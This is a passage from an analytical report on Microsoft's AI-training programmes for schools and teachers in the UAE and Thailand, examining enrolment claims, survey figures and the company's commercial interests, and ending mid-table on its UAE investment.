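GEMS teaches about one in eight of the UAE's pupils, but they make up about two-thirds of the students Microsoft promised in its Elevate announcement to train. The choice makes sense for a company with a large target, since one agreement with GEMS covers 47 schools. A figure presented as national therefore consists mostly of children whose parents chose, and could afford, one company's schools.

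GEMS pupils are less clearly an elite than private-school pupils would be in many countries, because about three in four pupils in the UAE attend private schools and some GEMS schools are fairly cheap. The group's average fee in Dubai is 48,325 dirhams a year (about $13,000), compared with 37,708 dirhams ($10,000) at other private schools, according to *GEMS Schools vs the Rest*. But GEMS Founders School charges an average of 31,800 dirhams, according to *Hidden-Gem Dubai Schools* (2026), from the same site. Most of the 20,000 places GEMS plans to add over three years will also be in cheaper schools.

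Public school pupils have separate AI lessons. Sarah Al Amiri, the education minister, said in August 2025 that younger pupils would have one class every two weeks on the benefits and harms of AI, while the oldest would concentrate on using it effectively. The younger pupils probably get fewer than twenty lessons a year, but the lessons continue each year and every pupil gets them. A GEMS student who took one short fluency course might well have had less teaching about AI. Public school teachers can also train through a separate programme, which the ministry opened to all of them in May 2026 (UAE Ministry of Education, *Ministry of Education and Hamdan Bin Mohammed Smart University*, 2026).

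The pupils most likely to miss out are therefore at inexpensive private schools outside GEMS. The Indian High School in Dubai, for example, charges an average of 7,995 dirhams, about a sixth of the GEMS average. Such schools do not have to teach the public school AI subject, and they have much less money for software and robotics centres. Some private schools teach AI anyway. Habitat School in Ajman has done so since 2019, and Bloom World Academy in Dubai offers a qualification in AI from age 14.

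In September 2026, Saseendran reported, the cabinet agreed to introduce an AI curriculum across the education sector and to train 22,000 educators. This may narrow the gap, because if private schools have to follow the curriculum, their pupils will no longer depend on a partnership like the one at GEMS for basic AI lessons. Until then, Microsoft's courses would probably add more at a low-fee school with no AI teaching than at GEMS, which was already teaching the subject and has several other suppliers.

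## THAI Academy and free AI lessons for Thai students

Unlike in the UAE, most pupils in Thailand attend state schools. These schools teach nearly four in five of the pupils under Thailand's Ministry of Education, according to the ministry's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). An agreement with the ministry can therefore reach very large numbers of children, including poor and rural ones, since its schools and colleges have about 9.4 million pupils and 483,000 teachers.

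### The first million

Microsoft set the target of one million people before THAI Academy began. In 2024 Dhanawat Suthumpun, its managing director in Thailand, said the company aimed to train one million Thais in the financial year ending in June 2025, The Nation reported. When the programme began in April 2025, Microsoft set a deadline of the end of that year. It later reported that THAI Academy had "upskilled" 1.577 million Thais in the financial year to June, so by its own count it also met the earlier deadline.

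But THAI Academy was only ten weeks old at the end of June, so the 1.577 million almost certainly include people who took Microsoft courses before it began. In March 2026, Microsoft (2026) put the total at over two million in two years, again without saying how many were pupils or students.

It is also unclear what a person had to do to count as "upskilled". Only the branch for workers and job seekers has separate figures. By early May 2025, 40,521 people had taken part and 16,476 of them, about 41 percent, had completed the training and received certificates, according to Microsoft (2025). Some of the others were probably still studying. If the 1.577 million figure counts participants, far fewer people could have finished.

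By late 2025 Microsoft offered more than 280 courses in Thai, taught in video episodes of three to seven minutes, according to The Nation's *Microsoft and Department of Skill Development launch AI training initiative*. At the launch, Microsoft recommended three for newcomers. AI Basics covers the history and main ideas of AI, while AI Skills for Everyone teaches the everyday use of Microsoft's AI tools and Azure AI: Zero to Hero introduces future developers to Microsoft's cloud service.

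### Lessons on the national platform

The school lessons were to run on the National Digital Learning Platform (NDLP), the ministry's website for studying at any time and in any place. The AI courses would be optional, and pupils would choose them according to their interests.

The first-phase target of 600,000 high school students is just under a third of the 1.87 million pupils in upper-secondary education. Microsoft did not explain the number, but it matches the ministry's plan to give more than 600,000 tablets and laptops to pupils in grades 10 to 12 in 2025, reported by The Nation. The cabinet had authorised OBEC, the ministry's office for state schools, to spend over 15 billion baht on leasing the devices for five years, and the same project included improving the NDLP (Pattaya Mail's *Cabinet approves multi-year budgetary debts to support ‘learning anywhere and anytime’ initiative*).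 Microsoft may have taken its target from this plan, in which case 600,000 was the number of pupils who would have a device for the lessons rather than an estimate of how many would take them.

Microsoft said in June 2025 that the programme "targets" more than 600,000 students, but in March 2026 it described the NDLP as having "a reach that covers" more than 600,000. Reach could mean that these students have accounts, or only that their schools can use the platform. Neither Microsoft nor the ministry appears to have published how many students started or finished an AI lesson.

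The chatbots and agents for teachers also seem to have been unfinished in March 2026, when Microsoft wrote that the platform "is being further modernized" with AI tools. Thairath Online's *Ministry of Education Decides to Review and Modify Digital Skill/Credit Portfolio Project* (2026) reports that in July a ministry committee recommended assessing how well the NDLP was working before the government paid for another platform. This suggests that the ministry may not have had good figures on pupils' use of the AI lessons.

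The curriculum work with IPST, the science-teaching institute, and NECTEC, the computing research centre, could matter much more. Grades 4 to 12 contain nearly six million of the ministry's pupils, about ten times the NDLP target. But progress has been fairly slow. In August 2026 the government said it would add AI literacy to existing subjects, to spare pupils an extra course, and planned to complete a pilot by September (Thairath Online's *Yotsanan-Prasert” Kick Off Education Reform with 6 Pilot Policies through Innovation Zones* (2026)). On 2 December the education minister said the AI literacy framework still needed a final meeting and would come into use in January 2027, according to the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026).

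Neither article mentions Microsoft, and it is unclear whether the framework uses the material the company agreed to supply in 2025. If it does, Microsoft's introduction to AI could reach millions of pupils who never visit the NDLP.

### 4,500 teachers and 400,000 pupils

THAI Academy's original school plan was for 4,500 trained teachers to reach more than 400,000 pupils, or about 89 each. Those teachers would be fewer than 1% of all teachers under the ministry. The ministry's schools have about 19 pupils per teacher, but that ratio isn't the number of pupils each teacher meets. A secondary school teacher with three classes of 30 meets 90 pupils a week, while a primary school teacher who has one class all day meets far fewer.

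Microsoft has used much lower ratios of students to teachers elsewhere. For a later project with Bangkok's city government, it planned to train 5,000 teachers and prepare 50,000 students, or ten students per teacher. For AI for Teachers, the national course that followed, its estimate of the pupils affected works out to about 21 per teacher. At that ratio, the 4,500 teachers would have reached about 93,000 pupils, less than a quarter of the 400,000 announced. The announced figure therefore depends mostly on an assumption about class sizes and timetables.

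Even if accurate, the 400,000 figure would show only how many pupils had a trained teacher. Pupils would count towards it whether their teacher used Copilot to write a worksheet on rivers and never mentioned AI in class, or spent a term having them look for mistakes in a chatbot's answers. To find out what pupils had learned, the ministry would need to test them, ideally alongside pupils whose teachers had not taken the training.

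Microsoft does not appear to have reported how many of the planned 4,500 teachers it trained. AI for Teachers, a far larger course, soon followed.

### University courses and the credit bank

Microsoft and MHESI, the higher education ministry, had separate university plans for future developers and for everyone else. The target of 50,000 students was for those in technology fields. The Developer AI Skills Journey, a set of courses also open to the public, was meant to prepare learners for jobs such as AI engineer or data scientist.

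The short AI modules for students of other subjects run on a national platform called GETS (General Education and Transversal Skills). A history student, for example, could take a few for credit towards the general education that a Thai degree requires. This is probably the best-designed part of the programme, because credit gives students a reason to finish and universities have to record who passed. MHESI could therefore publish the number of students who passed, which would be a much better measure than the school platform's "reach", but it does not seem to have done so.

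In May 2026 MHESI also launched a 45-hour university course, AI for Future Workforce, with Google and the Thai telecoms company True. The Nation's *True, Google and Thailand's Government Launch Nationwide AI Literacy Drive* (2026) called it the country's first AI curriculum to carry credit, although eleven months earlier Microsoft had announced modules that would count towards a degree. Perhaps few universities had accepted those modules by then, or perhaps "first" referred to a full course. The initiative with Google and True is called AI for All Thais, the name Dhanawat used for Microsoft's plans in 2024.

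The two ministries also planned a national credit bank that would record what people had learned at school, at university or elsewhere. Learners would use a companion app to plan their studies and careers. A pupil could, in principle, pass an AI course at 16 and use the credit towards a degree years later.

In July 2026 the Ministry of Education decided to revise its Digital Skill/Credit Portfolio, which appears to be this plan or a closely related project, and to cancel the original supplier specifications. It wanted to avoid paying for functions that the NDLP or MHESI's platform already provided. In August the government announced a credit bank "sandbox", a trial in selected areas linked directly to the university admission system. Whether Microsoft's certificates will help students get into university depends on which courses that system accepts.

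### The national AI strategy and changes of government

The strategy behind these efforts aims for more than 10 million AI-literate people, about one Thai in seven, and more than 30,000 AI specialists. Microsoft gave 2030 as the target date in its June 2025 announcement, but later gave 2027 for the 10 million. The 2027 date fits the government's national AI plan, which runs from 2022 to 2027.

If the government accepts Microsoft's count, THAI Academy's 1.577 million people amount to about 16 percent of the literacy target. The specialist target is harder to compare because Microsoft planned to train 50,000 technology students, which is more than the national target for specialists. Most of them would presumably get a useful introduction but need more training before they could do specialist work.

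The politicians responsible for the strategy have changed several times since mid-2025. Anutin Charnvirakul became prime minister in September 2025, the third in two years (Taipei Times, 2025). Narumon Pinyosinwat succeeded Permpoon Chidchob, who had announced the education branch, as education minister. Anutin gave nine ministerial posts in his 2026 cabinet, including education, to Pheu Thai, the party that had led the government when THAI Academy began (Columbia Gorge News). Pheu Thai's Prasert Jantararuangthong started as education minister on 10 April (The Nation, *Thailand's Education Ministry launches 3 steps to cut school costs*).

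Prasert had launched THAI Academy with Dhanawat a year earlier, when he was digital minister. Microsoft's work continued under Anutin's first government. AI for Teachers opened in October 2025, and in March 2026 the prime minister met Brad Smith as Microsoft announced an investment of more than $1 billion in Thailand. No minister appears to have cancelled any part of THAI Academy. But Prasert ordered the review of the credit portfolio, so his support for AI training does not extend to every platform his predecessors planned.

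In August 2026 the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, Microsoft's original partner, launched its own scheme, TH-AI Passport. It is meant to give up to five million people access to more than 30 AI models from over 14 developers, along with a system for learning to use them. More than 1.3 million people registered in less than two weeks, according to Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026).

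Those registrations include students, but the ministry did not say how many. They were made before the platform opened, so they do not measure use. *Thailand's 1.6-bil-baht AI gamble* (The Star, 2026) reported that the scheme costs 1,621 million baht (about $50 million) and was controversial before anyone had logged in. For five million people, that is about 324 baht each, less than half the usual monthly price of Google's AI Pro subscription. The government must either have obtained a very large discount or expect most people to use the service lightly.

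With the scheme, the ministry that launched THAI Academy with Microsoft now offers both training and a choice of many companies' models.

### Google and other suppliers

Google has concentrated more on giving students its software. In November 2025 it agreed with the digital ministry to offer up to three million students a free year of AI Pro, which would normally cost 9,000 baht. Students had to be at least 18, which excluded most school pupils, and to register by 9 December, according to The Nation's *Google to offer one-year free Google AI Pro access* (2025). Microsoft's free courses cost much less to supply, but they do not expire after 12 months.

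Younger pupils can also take Google's courses. In March 2026, Google and True Corporation introduced Gemini Academy for Students and a module on AI literacy and safety, with free internet access for learners (Asia Education Review's *True Corporation & Google Partner to Boost AI Literacy for Thai Youth* (2026)).

OBEC works with both companies. By October 2025 it had run AI training in 700 pilot schools and for more than 60,000 students, according to Asia Education Review's *AI Integration In Education Gains Momentum In Thailand* (2025). The tools listed in the article include Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek but not Copilot. The article also gives a figure of more than two million trained teachers. Thailand has only about 568,000 teachers and lecturers, so this cannot be a count of individuals and may be a count of course attendances.

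Other companies have smaller or more specialised projects. Amazon's cloud business teaches AI and cloud computing with Thammasat University, and expanded the programme in 2026 (The Nation's *AWS ThaksaAI Expands AI and Cloud Skills Development to Learners Across Thailand*). Huawei, UNESCO and the Ministry of Education are working with ten schools in the northeast. Two of the schools received interactive displays, cameras and fast internet so that pupils in the other eight could join their lessons live, according to UN Thailand's *How smart classrooms are helping transform education in northeast Thailand*.

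Nobody appears to have published figures on which AI products Thai schools use, so Microsoft's share is unknown. Microsoft seems strongest in training teachers, while Google has made the larger offer of software to students. Microsoft's project for 5,000 teachers is with Bangkok's city government, which also planned to extend a Google laptop project to 437 schools by 2026, according to Google's *Advancing Thailand with AI*. Some of those teachers may well learn to plan lessons with Copilot and then teach them on Google's software.

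## The AI for Teachers course in Thailand

AI for Teachers aimed to reach 150,000 teachers within a year, almost a third of the 483,000 who work under the Ministry of Education. The course is more than thirty times the size of the teacher training in the original THAI Academy plan. OBEC and OVEC, the ministry's offices for basic and vocational education, connected the course with schools and colleges. IPST, the science-teaching institute, and ETDA, the electronic-transactions agency, wrote the curriculum with Microsoft.

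### Three modules and a ten-question test

The course has three modules of about six hours each. The first covers how AI works and how to use it responsibly. The second is about preparing Performance Agreements, the documents that Thai state teachers' yearly appraisals are based on. The third is about classroom teaching, including how to assess pupils and give them feedback.

Teachers took the live lessons on Microsoft Teams. IPST's *โครงการ AI for Teachers* (2025), a Thai description of the course, explains how they earned a certificate. A teacher registered online, booked a time and entered a code to prove attendance. After the lesson, the teacher had 72 hours to take a 15-minute test of ten questions, with a pass mark of 70 percent. Each module had its own certificate. Teachers who passed all three modules also received a diploma and could attend a two-day workshop on making teaching videos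 with AI and then enter a national competition.

According to Microsoft, over 36,000 primary and secondary teachers joined the first online sessions, which began on 15 October 2025. Anyone who missed them could watch recordings until 20 November and still get a certificate. Microsoft then planned to train another 100,000 vocational teachers and other educators by January 2026.

Eighteen hours is enough for a decent introduction, and the course covered more than Microsoft's products. IPST based it on UNESCO's ethical guidance and an international framework for AI literacy, which includes using, creating with, managing and designing AI. The test was much less demanding. Seven correct answers can show that a teacher remembers the main points of a six-hour module, but not that the teacher can plan a better lesson with AI or spot a mistake in a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis. IPST's description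 also does not mention supervision, so a teacher could presumably have used Copilot to answer the questions.

The competition was more demanding, because teams had to make something a class could use. The winning team produced a biology lesson on reflexes. The runners-up made a lesson on the water cycle and Thailand's royal rainmaking project, and a cartoon that teaches young children toilet hygiene. Only 41 teams took part, so these lessons are weak evidence of what the other teachers could do by the end.

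### Performance Agreements

A third of the course was about the teachers' own appraisals. Every state teacher must write a Performance Agreement (PA) each financial year, according to a manual by OBEC (2022). In the first part, the teacher sets out the year's ordinary teaching, support for teaching, and professional development. The second part is a "challenge", a problem in pupils' learning that the teacher agrees to tackle. A mathematics teacher might promise that 70 percent of a class will be able to add fractions, up from half, and would have to explain how to achieve and measure this. The head of the school approves the agreement, and a committee assesses the teacher against it at the end of the year.

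That assessment helps decide whether teachers get pay rises, keep their professional rank or are promoted to a higher one. Under earlier promotion rules, one of the middle ranks brought an extra 12,000 baht (about $370) a month, or 2.88 million baht for a teacher with 20 years left to work, according to The Nation's *Ray of hope for Thai education system*.

A teacher with no particular interest in AI might still sign up for a free course that helps with this document. The course also opened at a good time, two weeks into a new appraisal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September according to the dates on a standard form, *แบบข้อตกลงในการพัฒนางาน (PA)*. A certificate could also serve as evidence of professional development, which every teacher's agreement has to cover.

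Thai researchers had already looked at teachers' difficulties with the system. *Guidelines of Teacher Development with Criteria and Academic Ranks Assessment Method* (Kaewwongwan and Tantranont, 2024) examined what help teachers at a vocational college in Chiang Mai needed with the appraisal rules. *Guidelines for Developing the Performance Agreement (PA) of Teachers* (Suksree, Sumeto and colleagues, 2025) examined how primary teachers in part of a southern province prepared their agreements. One of IPST's stated aims for the course was to fit AI into the PA framework.

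Microsoft does not appear to have published enrolment by module, so the number of teachers who came mainly for this one is unknown. It would have appealed less to private-school teachers, who could also take the course but are not civil servants. If state teachers enrolled mainly because of the appraisal, high enrolment would be weaker evidence that they wanted to use AI in class.

The module could help teachers write better plans for the year if they ask Copilot to point out vague targets or suggest ways to measure them, but some may simply have it write the whole agreement. The Nation reported that under Thailand's earlier rules, many people made a living by writing academic projects for teachers who wanted higher ranks. A chatbot can now do much of that work for free. OBEC's manual offers some protection because it tells committees to judge teachers mainly by their actual work and their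 pupils' results, and to put little weight on documents.

The system was still in place after the course began. In December 2025 the commission in charge of teachers' careers decided that, from May 2026, winners of top national or international awards could use those awards when applying for the senior ranks. These applicants must still write agreements and pass the digital appraisal, according to Thairath Online's *Teachers Civil Service Board Approves Criteria for Evaluating Empirical Work Awards* (2025). The commission decides which awards qualify, and it is unclear whether a prize in the AI for Teachers competition would qualify.

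### The results to March 2026

Microsoft and the ministry reported in April 2026 that 160,507 educators had completed the training between October and March, and that 135,560 of them already had certificates. The number who completed the course had passed the target of 150,000 in about half the time allowed. But Microsoft's *From One Classroom to a Nationwide Movement* describes the aim as training and certifying more than 150,000 educators, and the number certified was still about 14,400 short.

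The gap of almost 25,000 between the two figures is odd because, according to IPST's description, teachers would receive certificates within seven days. Some teachers may have finished in the last days of March and still been waiting for their certificates. Others may have attended the lessons without passing the test, in which case the "completed" figure overstates how many finished the course.

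Microsoft also did not say whether completing the course meant one module or all three. A teacher could get a certificate after six hours, but the full course took 18. The total time Thai teachers spent on it could therefore range from under a million hours, if everyone did one module, to about 2.9 million, if everyone did all three. The number of diplomas would settle the question, and the organisers must have it, since only diploma holders could enter the workshop.

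Even on the less generous reading, this is a large achievement. Within six months, the number of people who had received a certificate was more than a quarter of the number of teachers under the ministry, and each recipient should have passed at least one test. No other programme in this group has a result as large and as specific.

The third headline figure is much weaker. Microsoft reported that the course had "collectively impacted" 3,326,065 students, about 35 percent of the ministry's pupils. That is 20.7 students for each of the 160,507 teachers, close to the ratio of about 19 in the ministry's schools. Microsoft did not explain the calculation. It may have multiplied the number of teachers by an average, or added up class sizes from registration forms. Either way, like the 400,000 pupils in the THAI Academy plan, the figure measures reach, not learning.

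In Microsoft's own survey, about 67 percent of respondents used AI in the classroom, which suggests that many of these pupils' teachers did not. If that rate held for everyone who completed the course, roughly 108,000 teachers would be using AI in class, and they would teach some 2.2 million pupils at the same ratio of pupils to teachers.

In October 2026, half a year after the results came out, Microsoft was promoting its next Thai programme with a very different figure. Spring News' *Microsoft Elevate AI and Jobs for Thailand* (2026) cites Microsoft research that found 77 percent of students had never had formal AI training from their school or university. The article's introduction applies this figure to Thai children, but the text does not specify where the students were. Both figures could be right, because a student whose teacher makes worksheets with Copilot can count as "impacted"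 without having had any formal AI training.

### Microsoft's survey of 1,414 educators

Most claims about the course's effects come from one Microsoft survey of 1,414 school administrators and participating teachers. A random sample of this size would normally give results within about three percentage points of the true figures for all trained teachers.

But Microsoft did not explain how it chose these people, or how many others it asked. If it sent a link to all 160,507 and fewer than one in a hundred replied, the replies would come mostly from enthusiasts. If schools picked the respondents, head teachers might well have chosen the staff who used AI most. Respondents also knew they were answering the company that had provided the training.

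The largest percentages look suspicious. According to Microsoft, 99.7 percent said that AI significantly helps to reduce learning gaps, particularly for slow learners and pupils with language barriers. If all 1,414 people answered, about four disagreed, even though some 460 had not used AI in class. Some of those 460 were probably administrators, who may have seen it used in other people's lessons. If only the 950 who had used AI in class answered, the result is easier to understand but covers far fewer people. Either way, the figure measures only what educators believe, because no pupils were tested.

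The figure of 98 percent for teachers who felt much more confident with AI has a similar problem. Microsoft limited this figure to "adopters", meaning teachers who had started to use AI. People who try a tool and dislike it tend to stop, and so drop out of this group. If the adopters are the same 950 people, 98 percent of them is 931, or about 66 percent of everyone surveyed. That is still a good result for a short course, and would have been fairer to publish. Asia Education Review's *AI For Teachers Upskills 160K Thai Educators In Thailand* (2026) repeated the 98 percent without the qualification.

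Microsoft reported that teachers saved an average of four hours a week, which "translates to approximately 153,000 reclaimed teacher-hours per year", or the work of 95 full-time teachers. Assuming 40 working weeks in a year, each teacher would save 160 hours a year, so the total corresponds to about 956 teachers. It therefore cannot be the saving from the whole course, although it appears below the figure of 160,507 trained educators.

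That is almost exactly the number of respondents who used AI in class, 950. The figure of 95 full-time teachers matches exactly, since 950 people saving four hours a week each would save 3,800 hours, the work of 95 people on a 40-hour week. So Microsoft added up only the time saved by the teachers in its survey.

Microsoft was somewhat cautious in counting only the survey respondents' savings. If it had assumed that all 160,507 people trained saved as much, it could have claimed almost 26 million hours a year, the work of about 16,000 teachers. But the published wording makes the savings look too small, because a reader who divides 153,000 hours among everyone trained will conclude that the course saved each teacher less than an hour a year. The true total is probably between 153,000 and 26 million hours, but the survey can't be used to narrow that range without knowing how typical its respondents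 were.

The four hours are an estimate from memory. A teacher may remember a worksheet that took ten minutes instead of an hour but forget an evening spent correcting a bad one. Diaries kept for a week before the course and again some months later would be more reliable.

Even then, the survey would need a comparison group. AI products improved and spread quickly over those six months, and many teachers would have become more confident with them without any course. The organisers had a fairly easy way to check, because they trained school teachers first and most vocational teachers later. They could have put the same questions to vocational teachers who were still waiting. (Controlled studies of AI in teaching do exist, and they measure pupils' results as well as teachers' opinions.)

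Of the respondents, 94.8 percent saw students using AI more responsibly and safely, and 76.3 percent noticed significant changes in engagement and creativity. Microsoft also reported that 88.6 percent of schools had an AI policy or were developing one. That figure doesn't separate the two groups, and it may count some schools more than once because several respondents could have come from the same school.

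### The case for the course

The ministry's case for the course is mainly about fairness. Pitak Sotthayakhom, an OBEC official who represented the education minister when the results came out, said the course fitted the ministry's policy of improving teachers' AI skills so that all students would have equal opportunities to learn. Caroline McGrath, Microsoft's AI skills director for Asia, argued that pupils will need AI in almost any job, and that adaptive tools can help those who are multilingual or neurodivergent.

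The best argument for the course may simply be that students already use AI. More than half of Thai students use it at least once a week, which is above the OECD average, according to Post Today's *รัฐบาลไทยจับมือ Microsoft ยกระดับทักษะ AI ขับเคลื่อนสู่อนาคต* (2026). Their teachers have to deal with AI whether or not they want it in their lessons, and a teacher who has never used a chatbot will find it hard to explain why its answer to a homework question is wrong.

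Microsoft's most detailed example is the winning team, Potisak Potisen and Pisit Saita, who teach chemistry and biology at a science high school in Phitsanulok. They made their reflex lesson with Copilot and other AI tools. Potisak developed the story and images, while Pisit checked the science and did the editing. Microsoft's *Empowering STEM teachers to co-create, save time, and build more responsible AI* (2026) reports that the method cut the time needed to make such materials by 70 to 80 percent, from weeks to hours. Potisak said the real benefit was having time to walk over to a student, ask questions and explain again.

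He also described a student who used to copy AI answers without understanding them. After seeing how the teachers checked and revised Copilot's work, the student began to use AI for ideas and explanations and wrote the final version himself. The course should produce this kind of change, and a teacher is well placed to notice it.

The evidence on learning is weaker. Students scored above 80 percent on the reflex topic, but Microsoft gave no score for an earlier class or for a class that had the ordinary lesson. The students' school teaches science beyond the standard curriculum, so they might have scored that high anyway. The two teachers also won a national competition, which makes them among the least typical in the programme.

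### Workload, rural schools and outside views

Assessments of the course from outside the partnership are hard to find. Asia Education Review called the survey results "striking" but repeated them without testing them. The more critical coverage has been about AI in schools generally. *Thailand's Academics Fear AI Could Cost Students Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Kim, June 2026) reports a concern that is particularly relevant to the third module. A teacher who learns to produce lessons faster does not necessarily learn to set work that pupils have to think through for themselves.

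Politicians have been most eager to take up the claim that AI reduces teachers' workload. In October 2026 Prasert Jantararuangthong, the education minister, said that using AI for paperwork saved teachers an average of eight hours a week, Post Today reported. The article gives no source for that figure, which is twice the one in Microsoft's survey. The commission in charge of teachers' careers sets the minimum workload of a primary or secondary teacher at 20 hours a week, 12 of them in class, according to OBEC's manual. Many teachers presumably work far more, but eight hours would still be a very large saving.

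If the survey is right that teachers save four hours a week, they would recover the 18 hours spent on the full course in less than five weeks. Teachers whose main burden is teaching or looking after children would benefit less. The course saves teachers time on appraisal documents that the ministry itself requires. The ministry could shorten those documents, which would help every teacher, including the roughly two-thirds who did not take the course.

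*FSQL Validation Final Report* (2026), a study of school quality in Thailand, describes "persistent and widening performance gaps across schools". A free online course is open to a teacher in a remote village on the same terms as one in Bangkok, which is an advantage over workshops in a provincial capital. But taking part can be harder for the village teacher, who may have a slow connection and perhaps no colleague to cover a class during a live session, though the recordings would have helped with that.

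Microsoft does not appear to have published the number of trained teachers by province or school size. If most of the teachers came from well-equipped schools, the course could have widened the gap between schools, even if AI helped slower pupils within each class. The schools in Microsoft's published stories tend to be well placed to use AI. One of them, Wattana Wittaya Academy, is Thailand's oldest girls' boarding school and belongs to Microsoft's network of showcase schools.

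A much smaller project in the northeast trained rural teachers in person. In March 2026, 45 teachers from the smart-classroom pilot schools met in Buriram for two days of training, which covered the smart-classroom tools and drew on UNESCO's AI framework for teachers, according to UN Thailand. Marina Patrier, UNESCO's head of education in Bangkok, said that "technology alone has never been enough". In-person training costs far more per teacher than the online course and could not have reached 160,000 people in six months. It would probably suit schools where teachers have had little chance to practise, and they could take the online course first as preparation.

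### Further courses in 2026

Microsoft's partners have since continued this work both with the company and on their own. From July to September 2026, IPST ran its own free online course on AI in the classroom, also with a certificate, according to a notice on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Its three units covered the basics of AI, AI as a teacher's assistant, and AI literacy, so it overlapped considerably with AI for Teachers.

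In September, IPST, ETDA and OBEC signed an agreement on the ethical use of AI with Silpakorn University and the national office that assesses school quality. By then, their ethics curriculum had reached 100 schools and 100 lead teachers, according to a press release on ThaiPR.NET (2026). The assessment office's involvement could be useful because its job is to evaluate schools and it did not help run Microsoft's course.

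Microsoft's own next step, in October, was Microsoft Elevate AI and Jobs for Thailand, whose partners include OVEC, MHESI, the Federation of Thai Industries and the recruitment site JobsDB. Prasert said vocational colleges would be the first to include its courses and certificates in their teaching. The programme is meant to connect people who finish the training with job vacancies, so its organisers should be able to report how many found work.

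## What Microsoft gains from education programmes

Most of what these programmes supply is free to schools and teachers. Microsoft provides much of it through an organisation that also sells software to schools, in countries where the company is building data centres, so it has commercial as well as charitable reasons for the programmes. It is much harder to establish how much business they bring in.

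### Donations and sales in one organisation

Microsoft launched Elevate on 9 July 2025 to replace its charitable arm, Microsoft Philanthropies, and a team that worked with nonprofits (Microsoft, 2025). The company promised to give schools, colleges and nonprofits more than $4 billion in cash and in AI and cloud technology over five years, and to help 20 million people earn an AI credential within two years. Elevate was to have about 300 employees, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A week after layoffs linked to AI cost, Microsoft pledges $4B*.

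The $4 billion in donations comes to roughly $800 million a year, about 1 percent of the $80 billion Microsoft spent on data centres in the year before the launch. Microsoft did not say how much of the $4 billion is cash, which matters because a software licence costs its maker much less to supply than the list price, particularly if the school would never have bought it.

Elevate also handles sales to these customers. Microsoft called it part of its "non-commercial business model" and said it would reinvest a share of the profits in nonprofit programmes, but did not specify the share. Digital Watch's *Elevating AI skills for all*, which reports a talk by Microsoft's Naria Santa Lucia, also lists influence on product development and public policy advocacy among Elevate's functions. Elevate can therefore train a country's teachers, sell software to its schools and press its government for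 more AI education.

The launch also gave Microsoft useful publicity after it had cut about 15,000 jobs in the previous two months, as GeekWire pointed out. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said AI was not the main reason for the cuts.

Elevate for Educators followed in January 2026. Through it, Microsoft offers teachers an online community, free courses in more than 13 languages, and a free credential developed with the educators' association ISTE+ASCD. Teachers earn recognition as they progress, and school districts and ministries can now earn it too. When announcing the programme, Microsoft also promoted the paid version of Copilot and a lesson-making app for Copilot+ PCs, its most advanced laptops. It repeated its target of 20 million credentials "in the next two years" six months after first setting it. Taken literally, this moved the deadline from July 2027 to January 2028.

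### From a free course to a paid licence

A free course can lead to a sale. Teachers learn on Microsoft's product and can keep using Copilot Chat afterwards if their school already has Microsoft accounts. This earns Microsoft nothing extra at first, but the school now has staff who know Copilot, and a competitor's product might require new accounts, more training and another privacy review.

Some teachers will then want more than the free version can do. Microsoft now offers the free chat inside its Office programs, but only the paid licence lets Copilot draw on the school's stored emails, documents and meetings. The company also generally charges for agents in Copilot Chat, although some, such as a study helper for pupils, are free. The paid licence includes agents. At $18 per user per month, a secondary school would pay $21,600 a year to license 100 staff, and about $238,000 if it added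 1,000 pupils.

Until December 2025, schools paid the business price of $30 a month, and only adults could have a licence (Hardin-Borbely, *Microsoft Announces New Academic Offering for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025). At CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, the price then fell from $360 to $216 per user per year, a cut of 40 percent (*Microsoft 365 Copilot License Price Drop*, 2026). The size of the cut suggests that many schools had found $30 a month too expensive. The new licence is also open to students aged 13 and over, which makes most secondary school pupils potential customers.

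Microsoft announced the lower price in October 2025 together with new free tools for planning lessons and studying. It raised many of its business prices in July 2026 but left education prices unchanged (Microsoft, 2026).

University students can become customers without their university buying anything. In the United States, Microsoft offers them 12 free months of Microsoft 365 Premium, a subscription for individuals that includes Copilot. They must use a personal account and enter payment details. After a year the subscription renews at $19.99 a month unless they cancel, so students who forget to cancel also start paying. The terms vary by country. In Malaysia, students get a free year of a cheaper subscription, then a period at half price, 22 ringgit a month.

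The prices, the automatic renewals and Elevate's sales role are documented. It is reasonable to infer that training leads schools to buy licences, but Microsoft does not appear to have published how many schools bought licences after their teachers took a course, or how many students kept paying after the free year. A trained teacher may be happy with Copilot Chat for years. The free year for students also does not seem to be part of the UAE and Thai programmes, since Microsoft did not announce one in either.

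School licences would bring Microsoft little revenue in the UAE. If all 40,000 teachers in the Elevate announcement had one, Microsoft would earn about $8.6 million a year at list price, compared with the nearly $2 billion a year it plans to spend in the country. The main commercial benefits are more likely to come from contracts outside schools, the government's goodwill, and pupils who later choose Microsoft's products at work.

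### The comparison with drug companies

At a Microsoft workshop in Manhattan in the summer of 2025, the New York Times reporter Natasha Singer watched about 200 teachers practise using Copilot to write emails to parents and adapt lesson plans. The workshop reminded her of seminars that drug companies had organised for doctors, according to *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn*, The Next Web's summary of her later investigation. The pharmacologist Adriane Fugh-Berman told her that "industry funds what helps industry".

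The comparison works well in one respect, because the person who attends the training usually does not pay for the product. A doctor prescribes a drug that the patient or an insurer pays for, and a teacher who wants the paid version of Copilot asks the school to buy it. But a doctor can prescribe the drug immediately, while a teacher normally has to persuade a head teacher or a ministry, so any effect on sales would be slower and harder to detect.

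According to The Next Web, Smith replied that companies had stepped in because public schools were not doing their job. He conceded that public education should not have to work this way. He was talking about American schools, and his argument fits the UAE and Thailand less well. The UAE's education ministry had introduced its own AI subject before Elevate UAE began, and Thailand's science-teaching institute helped write the teachers' course. Microsoft probably helped both countries train teachers faster, but neither government had left the subject to companies.

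Microsoft also argues that countries benefit from AI only if many people can use it. Smith and Roslansky (2025) wrote in *New White House commitments empower teachers, students, and job seekers* that AI's promise "depends on how broadly it's diffused". Microsoft sells AI, so this public aim largely coincides with its commercial interest. Smith acknowledged this fairly openly when he set out the UAE investment, writing that shareholders "rightly expect" growth and that Microsoft also judges itself by the opportunities it creates locally.

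A course can benefit both teachers and Microsoft. But it may not prepare teachers to recognise when a competitor's product, or no AI at all, would be better for a lesson, because Microsoft has less reason than a ministry to teach that.

### The UAE investment and its chips

Microsoft divided its $15.2 billion investment as follows, in rounded figures:

| | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 | Total |
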